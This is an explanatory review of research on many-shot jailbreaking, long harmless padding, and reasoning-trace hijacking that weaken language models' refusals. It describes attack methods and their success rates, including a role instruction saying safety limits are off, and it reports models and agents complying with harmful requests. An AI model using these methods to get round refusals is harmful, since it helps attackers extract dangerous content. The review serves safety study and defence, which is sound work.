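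Other curves fit about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared both of these formulas with two others on small models trained on artificial data. Fitted to all the data, each formula had an average error of 2.7% or 2.8%. When Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for a formula that treats the model as updating its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, 6.2% for the simple power law, and 11.4% for the modified power law, which was the highest of the four. The steady fall in negative log-likelihood is therefore better established than the curve's exact shape, which heavily affects any forecast far beyond the tested number of shots.

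### Why long answers are different

In the yes/no example, the negative log-likelihood gives the chance of compliance directly, because there is only one harmful answer. A request for instructions has a huge number of possible harmful answers, but the negative log-likelihood measures the chance of only the one the experimenters prepared.

Anil and colleagues add up the negative log-likelihood of every token in that answer. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a 37% probability, given the tokens before it, each token contributes about 1 and the total is about 200. The chance of producing exactly that text is then about 1 in 10^87, even though the model might comply every time in different words.

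The real measurements show the same gap. At 64 shots, Claude 2.0 already gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of the harmful requests, but the totals were still in the hundreds. With totals that large, the formula for a one-token answer would give a success rate of practically zero.

When answers are long, even a completely willing model can word its reply in many ways, so the floor *K* can be well above zero without offering any protection. A falling curve for such answers shows that the examples are pushing the model towards replies like the prepared one, though perhaps only in length and tone. Measuring how often the model complies still requires sampled replies and a judge.

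### Is this ordinary in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking works the same way as in-context learning on harmless tasks. To check, they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six standard question sets, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the intended answers followed power laws here too. Anthropic had not yet trained this model to be an assistant, so the pattern doesn't depend on safety training.

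They call this "some evidence" for a shared mechanism, which seems about right. A completely different curve for jailbreaking would have counted against the idea. But two processes can produce similar curves for different reasons, especially when several formulas fit the data almost equally well.

A stronger argument would identify the parts of the model that do the learning. The best-known candidates are induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes them as predicting B when a prompt contains A followed by B, and later A again. For example, if an unusual name like "Marta Quill" appears early in a story, the head makes "Quill" more likely the next time the model reads "Marta".

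This takes two layers of attention. In the earlier layer, the token "Quill" picks up the information that "Marta" came just before it. In the later layer, the second "Marta" attends to "Quill" because of this information, and the layer copies "Quill" forward.

Anil and colleagues used a simplified model of this type to show how a power law could arise:

1. The early layers gather the information from each example at that example's last token.
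2. A single attention head reads those last tokens and averages what it finds.
3. The remaining layers answer the final question using that average.

Each example contributes a slightly different vector, so an average over a few examples is noisy. The variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. The probability of a harmful answer is a curved function of the average, so noise shifts the expected probability up or down in proportion to the variance. As examples accumulate, the expected success rate approaches its final level and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1.

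The same result can also arise because the head gives some attention to the prompt's first token, which carries no information about the task. If the head scored that token the same as each example, the token would get a fifth of the attention with four examples and about 1% with a hundred. As examples were added, the head's output would increasingly reflect them alone.

This shows that a plausible circuit can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models contain a circuit that does this during a jailbreak, and left that to future work. The simplified model also fixes the exponent at 1 in the standard case, while the exponents they measured varied with the size of the language model, so it can't be the full explanation.

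Later work has also changed the view of which attention heads matter. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact summary of a task, such as translating a word, that a model forms from the examples. Researchers can extract it and add it to the model's activations to make the model do the task without any examples.

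Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on prompts with ten examples. Disabling the function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, and the difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling only induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Some of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

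The simplified model from 2024 still fits after this change, because its averaging step was based on the early findings about function vectors and treats simple induction as a special case. Function vectors also make more sense than copying as an explanation of jailbreaks. The answer to a new harmful request isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it, but a summary of the task, such as "answer whatever the user asks", could carry over to the new request. Yin and Steinhardt studied ordinary language tasks, though, and didn't look at whether the same heads carry a tendency to comply.

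### Larger models often learn faster

If many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning, models that learn better from their prompts should be easier to attack. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 models of several sizes. The larger models tended to have a larger α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In their announcement post, they called this particularly concerning because larger models are also potentially the most harmful.

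The effect of model size varies by task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the negative log-likelihood on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems) was the sum of two terms, one that depended only on the number of examples and another that depended only on model size. Larger models therefore started from a better position but learned from the examples at the same rate as smaller ones. This pattern didn't hold on the psychopathy questions. The 2024 results support the claim that larger models often learn faster, but they don't show that every increase in size weakens refusal.

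### The drift away from refusal

Negative log-likelihood measures how the examples affect the output, but their effect can also be tracked in the model's activations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activation at the last token as they added harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. They plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map built from separate harmful and harmless prompts.

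With one example, the activations in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily across the map with two, four and eight examples, and with sixteen they were entirely on the harmless side, even though the request itself hadn't changed. This fits the gradual curves from 2024 better than a sudden change at some number of examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token reflect whether a model is about to refuse more than whether it has recognised harm. The drift at that token is therefore good evidence that refusal fades step by step, but it can't show whether the model stops recognising the request as harmful. It also doesn't prove that the harmful content of the examples is responsible, since harmless filler can weaken refusal too.

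Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading harmful examples changes the activations much as training on them would. They assume that the context acts like a small training step and derive which way that step would move the activation, but they don't establish that the model works this way. Because their formula averages over the examples, a hundred similar examples would move the activation about as far as one if the step size is fixed. The formula therefore doesn't by itself explain why more examples have more effect.

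### Layout, topic and combination

If the model is learning a pattern, the details of the examples should matter to the extent that they change the pattern. Anil and colleagues varied several of these details.

Changing the layout of the dialogue moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. The altered layouts seemed, if anything, to make the attack more effective, possibly because they looked less like the conversations used in safety training. When the researchers gave the speakers unfamiliar labels, the activations at those labels came to resemble the ones at the usual labels over the first few exchanges, even in conversations where they initially represented the two speakers the wrong way round. The model apparently inferred from the pattern who was speaking.

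The range of topics mattered more. When the final request was about deception and every example was about discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples about deception. For requests in most other categories, leaving out examples on the matching topic weakened the attack, but it still improved steadily with more examples.

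The model seems to infer a rule that covers the examples. If they are all of one type, a narrow rule explains them and doesn't extend to other requests. Diverse examples are hard to explain except by a general willingness to answer. In the HarmBench experiment, examples from the same category as the request also helped the attack, mainly when there were few of them.

Combining the attack with another type of jailbreak had mixed results. Adding a jailbreak based on competing objectives raised the probability of a harmful answer at every number of examples tested. On HarmBench, combined versions reached about 40%, compared with 31% for the examples alone. Adding an optimised string helped a lot when there were no examples, but much less when there were many. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string's effect depends on its position in the prompt, which changes when examples are added.

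### A replication on an open model

Most of the 2024 results come from a model that outsiders couldn't inspect. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the basic experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. They used three collections of harmful questions and the insult task, with up to 48 examples. The negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples.

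They also had two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge the replies. The table shows the share that the judges called inappropriate. Where they disagreed, it gives both figures:

| Test set | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 examples) |
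| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |

The replication confirms several parts of the original study on a different company's model: a few examples reduce refusal only a little, dozens reduce it much more, and insults are far easier to elicit than harmful help. It didn't test hundreds of examples, which wouldn't fit in the 8,192 tokens that Ackerman and Panickssery used. The judges decided only whether a reply went against typical safety training, so some of the replies they flagged may have been of little use. The replication also isn't fully independent, because Panickssery worked on the 2024 study too.

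When the examples used unfamiliar speaker labels, however, the attack almost never worked on the harmful questions, and its success on the insult task fell to between 54% and 73%. Ackerman and Panickssery speculate that a model this small can't interpret the new labels, so it misses the pattern. That would fit the in-context learning account, but the result also means that the 2024 finding about layout doesn't hold for every model.

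More recent models have generally resisted the attack better. Chen and colleagues measured success with Llama Guard 3. The rate still rose with the number of examples on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but at 256 shots it had reached only 10.7% and 12.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B it peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots and didn't go higher with more, while on Qwen2.5-7B it climbed from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256. (The main results in the same paper list 63.5% and 39.5% at 32 shots, so the exact numbers of shots for these two models are uncertain.)

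## Is length enough when the added text is harmless?

Adding examples to a many-shot prompt also makes it longer, so either the examples or the length could be what weakens refusal. Experimenters can separate the two by replacing the examples with harmless text of the same length. Harmless text greatly raises an attack's success rate on some models, but the effect depends on the model, the type of text and the other instructions in the prompt, and adding more text often weakens the attack.

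### Three phases

The main case for length comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues. They tested three Qwen 2.5 and three Llama 3 models on prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Each prompt had an opening instruction, then the added text, then a harmful request. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, excluding any that models such as GPT-4o answered when asked plainly. They ran each test five times, shuffling the examples each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

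Kim and colleagues used three opening instructions. The first was an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. The second was a role instruction that described the model as an unrestricted system with its safety limits off. The third was a jailbreak prompt that circulates publicly.

With the role instruction and harmful examples, success tended to peak at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fall as the examples accumulated, and in some models jump near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues call these phases initial weakness, degradation and rebound. The table shows success rates with harmful examples, taking the higher of the rates for one and two examples as the early peak:

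| Model | Ordinary instruction, 64K tokens | Ordinary instruction, 128K | Role instruction, no examples | Role, 1–2 examples | Role, 64K | Role, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 92% | 10% | 21% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 22% | 36% | 79% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.5% | 4% | 7% | 26% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
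| Llama-3.1-70B | 4% | 78% | 3% | 49% | 4% | 85% |

The rebound appeared mainly in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Model size doesn't explain it, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B are close to them in size and hardly changed. The tests doubled the length at each step, so the rebound could begin anywhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

These rates may overstate harmful compliance. GPT-4o identified harmful replies with 96% accuracy on a sample of 500, but its instructions were mainly to judge whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. A reply that accepted the request but was useless could therefore count as a successful jailbreak.

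### Length and the number of examples

To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At full length, the attack succeeded 92%, 87% and 64% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, and 88%, 85% and 80% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B. The late jump came at the same length in each case, even though the number of examples differed sixteenfold. They concluded from this that length matters more than the number of examples.

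That holds for the late jump, but less well at shorter lengths. On Llama-3.1-70B, prompts of about 8,000 tokens succeeded 6% of the time with 8 of the long examples, 2% with 32 of the medium ones and 68% with 128 of the short ones. Kim and colleagues say that the density of examples affects only the point at which the decline begins. For this model, though, the effect is large enough that attacks of the same length can usually fail or usually work, depending on the density.

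### Harmless and meaningless text

Kim and colleagues then changed what the text contained, keeping the role instruction. They used ordinary questions and answers, an equal mix of harmful and harmless ones, essays by the investor Paul Graham, and dummy Latin both as prose and laid out as a dialogue. They also repeated the same example over and over. These are the success rates at about 128,000 tokens:

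| Added text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Highest of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 87% | 85% | 14% |
| Harmful and harmless examples | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Varied harmless examples | 71% | 33% | 4% |
| Repeated harmful example | 4% | 79% | 3% |
| Repeated harmless example | 8% | 85% | 5% |
| Dummy Latin as dialogue | 10% | 76% | 12% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% | 16% |
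| Dummy Latin as prose | 18% | 95% | 27% |

At this length, an attack can succeed without harmful content in the added text, but its success depends heavily on the type of text. Across the types tested, success rates range from 4% to 87% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 15% to 95% for Llama-3.1-70B. The ranking of text types also varies by model, with essays working far better than dummy Latin on Qwen2.5-7B but far worse on Llama-3.1-70B.

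Harmless text often had its largest effect well below the maximum length. With the role instruction alone, Llama-3.1-70B answered about 3% of the requests. Adding 8,000 tokens of essays raised this to 91%, but the rate fell to 47% at 32,000 tokens and 15% at 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B also peaked at 8,000 tokens, where it answered 44%, and it answered none at 128,000. These results are good evidence that harmless text can strengthen another jailbreak, but they also suggest that more text isn't always more effective.

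On the Llama models, harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. Between one and eight harmless exchanges raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B to 83–90%, while the same numbers of harmful exchanges of similar length raised it to no more than 49%. Meta, which makes Llama, reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. This might explain the difference if the training taught the models to resist long runs of harmful dialogue but not harmless dialogue.

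Kim and colleagues looked for signs of this in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before Meta trained it to be an assistant. Harmful examples made the base model more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless ones had little effect. In the finished assistant, the harmful examples worked less well and the harmless ones better. This fits the idea that training shifted the weakness from harmful examples toward harmless ones instead of removing it, but the evidence is one comparison on one small model. A base model also hasn't learned to refuse, so when it gives no harmful answer after harmless examples, it may just be writing something else.

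### The role instruction

Kim and colleagues kept the role instruction in all their tests of harmless text. That instruction alone got Qwen2.5-14B to answer 36% of the requests, so the tests show how harmless text changes the effect of another jailbreak, but can't show whether it would break refusal by itself. The published results with the ordinary instruction cover only harmful examples, and even those had almost no effect until close to the maximum length.

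The position of the jailbreak instruction may also help explain why success falls in the middle phase. The instruction comes at the start of the prompt, so each addition moves it further from the request. The publicly circulating jailbreak prompt got an answer from Llama-3.1-70B 87% of the time with no examples, but 2% with 8,000 tokens of harmful examples. The long text may have weakened the effect of everything at the start of the prompt, including the jailbreak instruction, though the harmful examples could also have made the model more likely to refuse.

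Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found the same pattern with an instruction to behave safely. They placed varying amounts of text from old books between that instruction and a known jailbreak, then tested Qwen3.5-4B. The instruction protected the model well when there was little or no book text. As the text grew, the protection shrank, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than with the same book text and no instruction. Distance alone doesn't explain why the instruction became harmful, though it could explain why it lost its effect.

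If distance weakens both the developer's safety rules and the attacker's framing, harmless filler can help the attacker when it separates the request from the rules and hinder them when it separates the request from the framing. A test that changes only the total length can't distinguish these effects.

The range of models is also narrow. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because built-in filters would have affected the results, but they included Gemini 1.5 Pro because they could turn its filters off. Adding short essays raised the attack success rate on that model from 16% to 49%, but at the longest length tested the rate was 0.6%. With a repeated harmless example, the rate at the longest length was 3%, so neither kind of harmless text made the rate rise again at long lengths.

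### Why the 2024 results look different

In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, examples about discrimination alone failed to get answers about deception, while diverse examples worked. Both prompts contained many examples, so length can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues instead found that the range of topics made little consistent difference. The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

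| | Anil and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Claude 2.0 | Mainly open Qwen and Llama models |
| Source of examples | A model without harmlessness training | Mostly public datasets |
| Longest prompts | About 70,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| Main measures | Refusal classifier and negative log-likelihood | GPT-4o's verdict on the reply |
| Role instruction | None in the standard attack | Present in the topic tests |

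Kim and colleagues think the source of the examples may matter, but they didn't test this. If the examples have to be new to the model, public ones would work less well, because developers may already have used them in safety training. Topic diversity would then be less likely to help.

Their topic results also vary more than the summary suggests. At full length, examples about discrimination succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B 43% of the time, compared with 100% for examples about crime. On Qwen2.5-14B, single-topic sets succeeded between 32% and 72% of the time, compared with 14% for the varied set. But the single-topic sets contained between 804 and 1,022 examples and the varied set contained 512, so the sets differed in size as well as topic.

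The choice of measure affects the comparison too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as Kim and colleagues added examples, but the success rate stayed near zero. Likelihood also tends to rise as a prompt gets longer, for reasons unrelated to safety, so the drop in negative log-likelihood doesn't show whether the model learned from the examples or the prompt was just longer.

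Both studies could be right about the models they tested. Claude 2.0 gave more harmful answers as the prompt grew to 70,000 tokens, while the open models under an ordinary instruction almost always refused at that length. An experiment that could settle the matter would use the same models, requests and ordinary instruction throughout, and vary the number of examples separately from the length. With invented sizes, the two explanations predict different results:

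| Added text | If length is the cause | If the examples are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 200 short harmful examples, 20,000 tokens | Small effect | Large effect |
| The same 200 examples spread through essays, 100,000 tokens | Large effect | About the same as without the essays |
| Essays alone, 100,000 tokens | Large effect | No effect |
| 200 harmless examples, 20,000 tokens | Small effect | No effect, unless any dialogue will do |

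The experimenter would also need to test both public and newly written examples, and repeat the tests with the request in different places. A real result could fall between the two columns, because the examples and the length may strengthen each other's effects.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, ran a similar comparison on 15 safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe instead of answering it. They lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 words, either by surrounding an unsafe passage with neutral Wikipedia text or by repeating the passage. The share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught fell by 51 percentage points with the neutral text, but by only 18 points with the repeated passage. Most of the loss with the neutral text therefore came from dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage made up a smaller part of the input.

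They traced this to attention in six of the classifiers. Adding neutral text reduced the share of the decision token's attention on the unsafe passage by a factor of three to five. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while keeping only the same amount of random neutral text cut it to 24%. A chat model might miss a harmful request for the same reason, but it also has to write an answer, and the added text could interfere with that too.

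### Harmless text about the same subject

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested adding long harmless passages on the same subject as the harmful request, without any role instruction. It used 80 HarmBench behaviours and counted an attack as successful only if HarmBench's classifier labelled the reply as carrying out the harmful request. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral-7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%.

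Compared with the role-instruction tests, this is better evidence that harmless text can weaken refusal without a second jailbreak. But it doesn't show that length alone is enough, because on Llama-3.1-8B unrelated web-page code had much less effect than related passages of the same length. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model attends to related text, and so less to the request, but largely ignores unrelated text. Alternatively, educational passages may make the request look like part of a study task. Web-page code also differs from prose in more than its subject, so unrelated prose would have been a better control.

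The position of the request also mattered. At 20,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers most often when the request came before the passages and least often when it came after them. A browser agent built on GPT-4o was also more vulnerable when the harmful goal came at the start. Kim and colleagues always put the request at the end, where Shah and colleagues found the weakest effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues' figures may therefore understate the effect of harmless text.

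The added text has an effect even when the request comes at the start, where later passages can't change the activations at the request. It must therefore interfere later, perhaps by reducing how much information from the request reaches the start of the assistant's turn. This fits a failure to act on recognised harm better than a failure to recognise it, though Shah and colleagues didn't measure activations.

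They also calculated whether an attacker with a fixed number of tokens would do better with a longer prompt or more tries at a short one. For every token limit they considered, adding some context worked better than using all the tokens on repeated tries. So the added text doesn't help only because it uses more tokens. The calculation left out the resources needed to produce the passages.

### Compliance, refusal and failure

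Padding can lead to harmful compliance, refusal, or a failure to do the task at all. A refusal rate can't distinguish the first from the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter gives two models 100 harmful requests:

| Test | Refused | Gave harmful help | Failed at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no padding | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Model A, long padding | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Model B, long padding | 40 | 5 | 55 |

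Padding halves refusals in both models, but only model A becomes more dangerous. Model B has mostly stopped working.

In Shah and colleagues' tests, fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. On Mistral-7B, refusals kept falling as the text got longer, but the rate of harmful answers also fell slightly. On Qwen2.5-7B, putting the request near the middle of the text led to the fewest refusals and the fewest harmful answers. They think the model often missed the request there, which would explain why it neither refused nor answered.

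The problem is larger for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search or email. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with simulated tools, and matched them with harmless tasks. They added random tokens, fiction, related articles or other task descriptions, ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. They gave the models hints and detailed instructions to minimize how much planning ability limited the results.

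With random padding after the task, the four models behaved quite differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting level.
- Grok 4 Fast started by refusing about 80% of harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens it refused about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or half as many as before according to its results section. On harmless tasks its score had dropped to zero, so fewer refusals did not mean more effective harm.
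- DeepSeek-V3.1 coped best, losing about ten percentage points on harmless tasks. Its score on harmful tasks rose a little with up to 50,000 tokens, possibly because it refused slightly less often, and refusals then jumped near its maximum length.
- GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks at every length tested.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals have nothing to do with safety training. A model may decline a task because it can't find or follow it. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks, and the models ran through outside services that may have had their own filters. Without the harmless tasks for comparison, the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals would have looked like an improvement in safety.

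The type of padding mattered here too. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and other task descriptions. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Shah and colleagues got more harmful answers when they also put the padding after the request. These results could both hold if a distant request is harder both to refuse and to carry out, since a single reply demands less of the model than a series of tool calls.

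Hadeliya and colleagues also found that agents sometimes refused only after making at least one tool call. These late refusals were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew when the padding was long, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for harmful material and then declines to post it counts as refusing, although it has already done part of the task.

### Tests on newer models

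Most of these tests cover a small part of the context length that current models can read. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a median advertised context window of a million tokens for models released in 2026. The longest prompts in Kim and colleagues' study would fill about an eighth of that window.

Hadeliya and colleagues did one run at 800,000 tokens, using GPT-4.1-nano. The model refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, but its abilities had declined further, and it scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks. Because the run used one small model and random padding, it is weak evidence about larger models that handle long inputs well.

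In the broadest 2026 test, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues placed 100 AdvBench requests word for word inside unrelated book text of up to 64,000 tokens. They then gave 15 models a neutral instruction to describe the procedure in the text. On average, 100% of replies were safe with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% at every length, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

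Unrelated text therefore had little effect on most of these newer models, at least up to this length, but a large effect on one. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as safe unless it got the judge's top score for fulfilling the request, so failed answers also counted as safe. When they gave GPT-oss-20b harmless versions of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time with no book text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens. So its 99% safety rate on harmful requests at that length may include some failures to find or follow the request, as well as refusals.

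## Why can long reasoning before the answer weaken refusal?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and the trace becomes part of the context for the answer. A harmful request may then be followed by thousands of tokens of harmless text, much as when a user adds filler, except that the model wrote the text.

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse or comply by the start of its response. A reasoning model could decide before its reasoning trace, partway through it, or when it switches to the answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about which is usual. They provide good evidence that the content of the trace affects refusal, and weaker evidence that its length does.

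### Refusal dilution

The evidence that long reasoning weakens refusal comes mainly from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Its prompts combined a demanding but harmless puzzle with a harmful request. Reasoning models worked on the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, and then usually complied with the request. On 100 HarmBench requests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. It also succeeded every time on four other models, including DeepSeek-R1.

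These rates can't show that the length of the reasoning was responsible, because the prompts also disguised the request as part of the puzzle, and a second model kept revising them in response to the target's replies. A pilot test on s1-32B, an open model, gives better evidence about length. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged extra-long reasoning. But the last condition changed the prompt as well as the length. On GPT-5-mini, the full attack succeeded 72%, 76% and 68% of the time at minimal, low and high reasoning effort. Those differences amount to only a few requests out of 50.

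Zhao, Fu and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. As harmless reasoning gets longer, the harmful request gets a smaller share of the model's attention, and the refusal signal becomes too weak to cause a refusal. They tested this in three ways, mainly on Qwen3-14B, after confirming that the model has a working refusal direction. Erasing that direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%.

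The researchers first measured how the signal along this direction changed as the reasoning grew longer. They put the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests and cut the model's reasoning about the puzzle to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. In the later layers, the signal at the last token fell with length when the request was harmful and hardly changed when it was harmless. Because the researchers set the length, this is causal evidence that longer reasoning lowers the signal. The evidence linking the lower signal to compliance is only correlational here. The researchers also measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had turned to the request, so it might have recovered later.

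The next measurement was the ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt. It fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. This evidence about refusal is also correlational, and the ratio doesn't quite measure dilution, because it would have stayed the same if the reasoning had drawn attention away from both parts of the prompt in the same proportion. The fall suggests that attention shifted from the request to the puzzle.

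Finally, they disabled the attention heads whose ratio fell most as the reasoning grew. The refusal signal dropped more than when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. This is causal evidence that the chosen heads support the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusal through them, because disabling a head removes everything it does. A more direct test would be to restore those heads' attention to the request during long reasoning and check whether the model refuses again.

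### A sudden drop at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a refusal probe to every token. In several poorly protected reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed at about the level of well-protected models, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning. Models that resisted harmful requests well showed little or no drop. This pattern differs from the gradual fade through the trace that dilution predicts.

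Yin and colleagues have stronger causal evidence, because they checked the models' replies as well as their activations. Disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at those closing tokens brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly protected models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop in refusal score smaller and refusals more common. But they trained the probe on refused AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless chat, so its high scores during the reasoning may partly reflect the harmful subject.

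Both patterns could be real, because the traces are about different things. A model given a plain harmful request reasons about that request and so keeps considering the harm until it answers, while a hijacked model reasons mostly about a puzzle.

### Where the outcome is settled

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the trace affects the outcome at all. They generated five traces for each of about 2,400 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. If the trace had no influence, answers from the same trace would vary as much as answers from different ones. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores:

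| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the fall in standard deviation would occur even if the trace made no difference. For example, if a model refused 24 times out of 25 and complied once, the standard deviation over all 25 answers would be about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the five traces would be 0.08. Individual prompts give clearer evidence that the trace matters. On one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model complied after two of its five traces and refused after the other three, and all ten further answers from each trace agreed.

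To find where in the trace this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts for each model whose outcomes depended heavily on the trace, and regenerated the rest of the trace after each sentence. The outcome settled gradually for GPT-OSS-20B, but often after one sentence for the distilled Llama model, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. For the identity-theft request, one opening sentence led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 runs and another led to 0.00. Both sentences restated the task, and they differed mainly in whether they mentioned that someone was asking. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same larger model.

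Other evidence suggests that the decision happens even earlier. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) trained probes on the activation at the first token of the trace in four open models. Given one prompt that the model later refused and one that it answered, the probes told them apart correctly 84–95% of the time. The outcome also rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace. These results fit with the previous ones if the outcome of most requests is nearly settled at the start and the trace decides the close cases, which Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

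If the first fifth of a trace usually determines the outcome, another 40,000 tokens shouldn't matter much. That would be evidence against dilution as a general explanation for weakened refusal in reasoning models. Dilution may still apply to hijacking, where the model works on the puzzle first and reaches the request late in the trace.

### The amount of reasoning or its content?

The best test of content holds length constant. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about the same request. The words came from either the least safe or the safest of five distilled DeepSeek models. The table shows the percentage of replies to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe:

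| Model | Its own reasoning | Opening from the least safe model | Opening from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B (least safe) | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B (safest) | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 77% | 84% |

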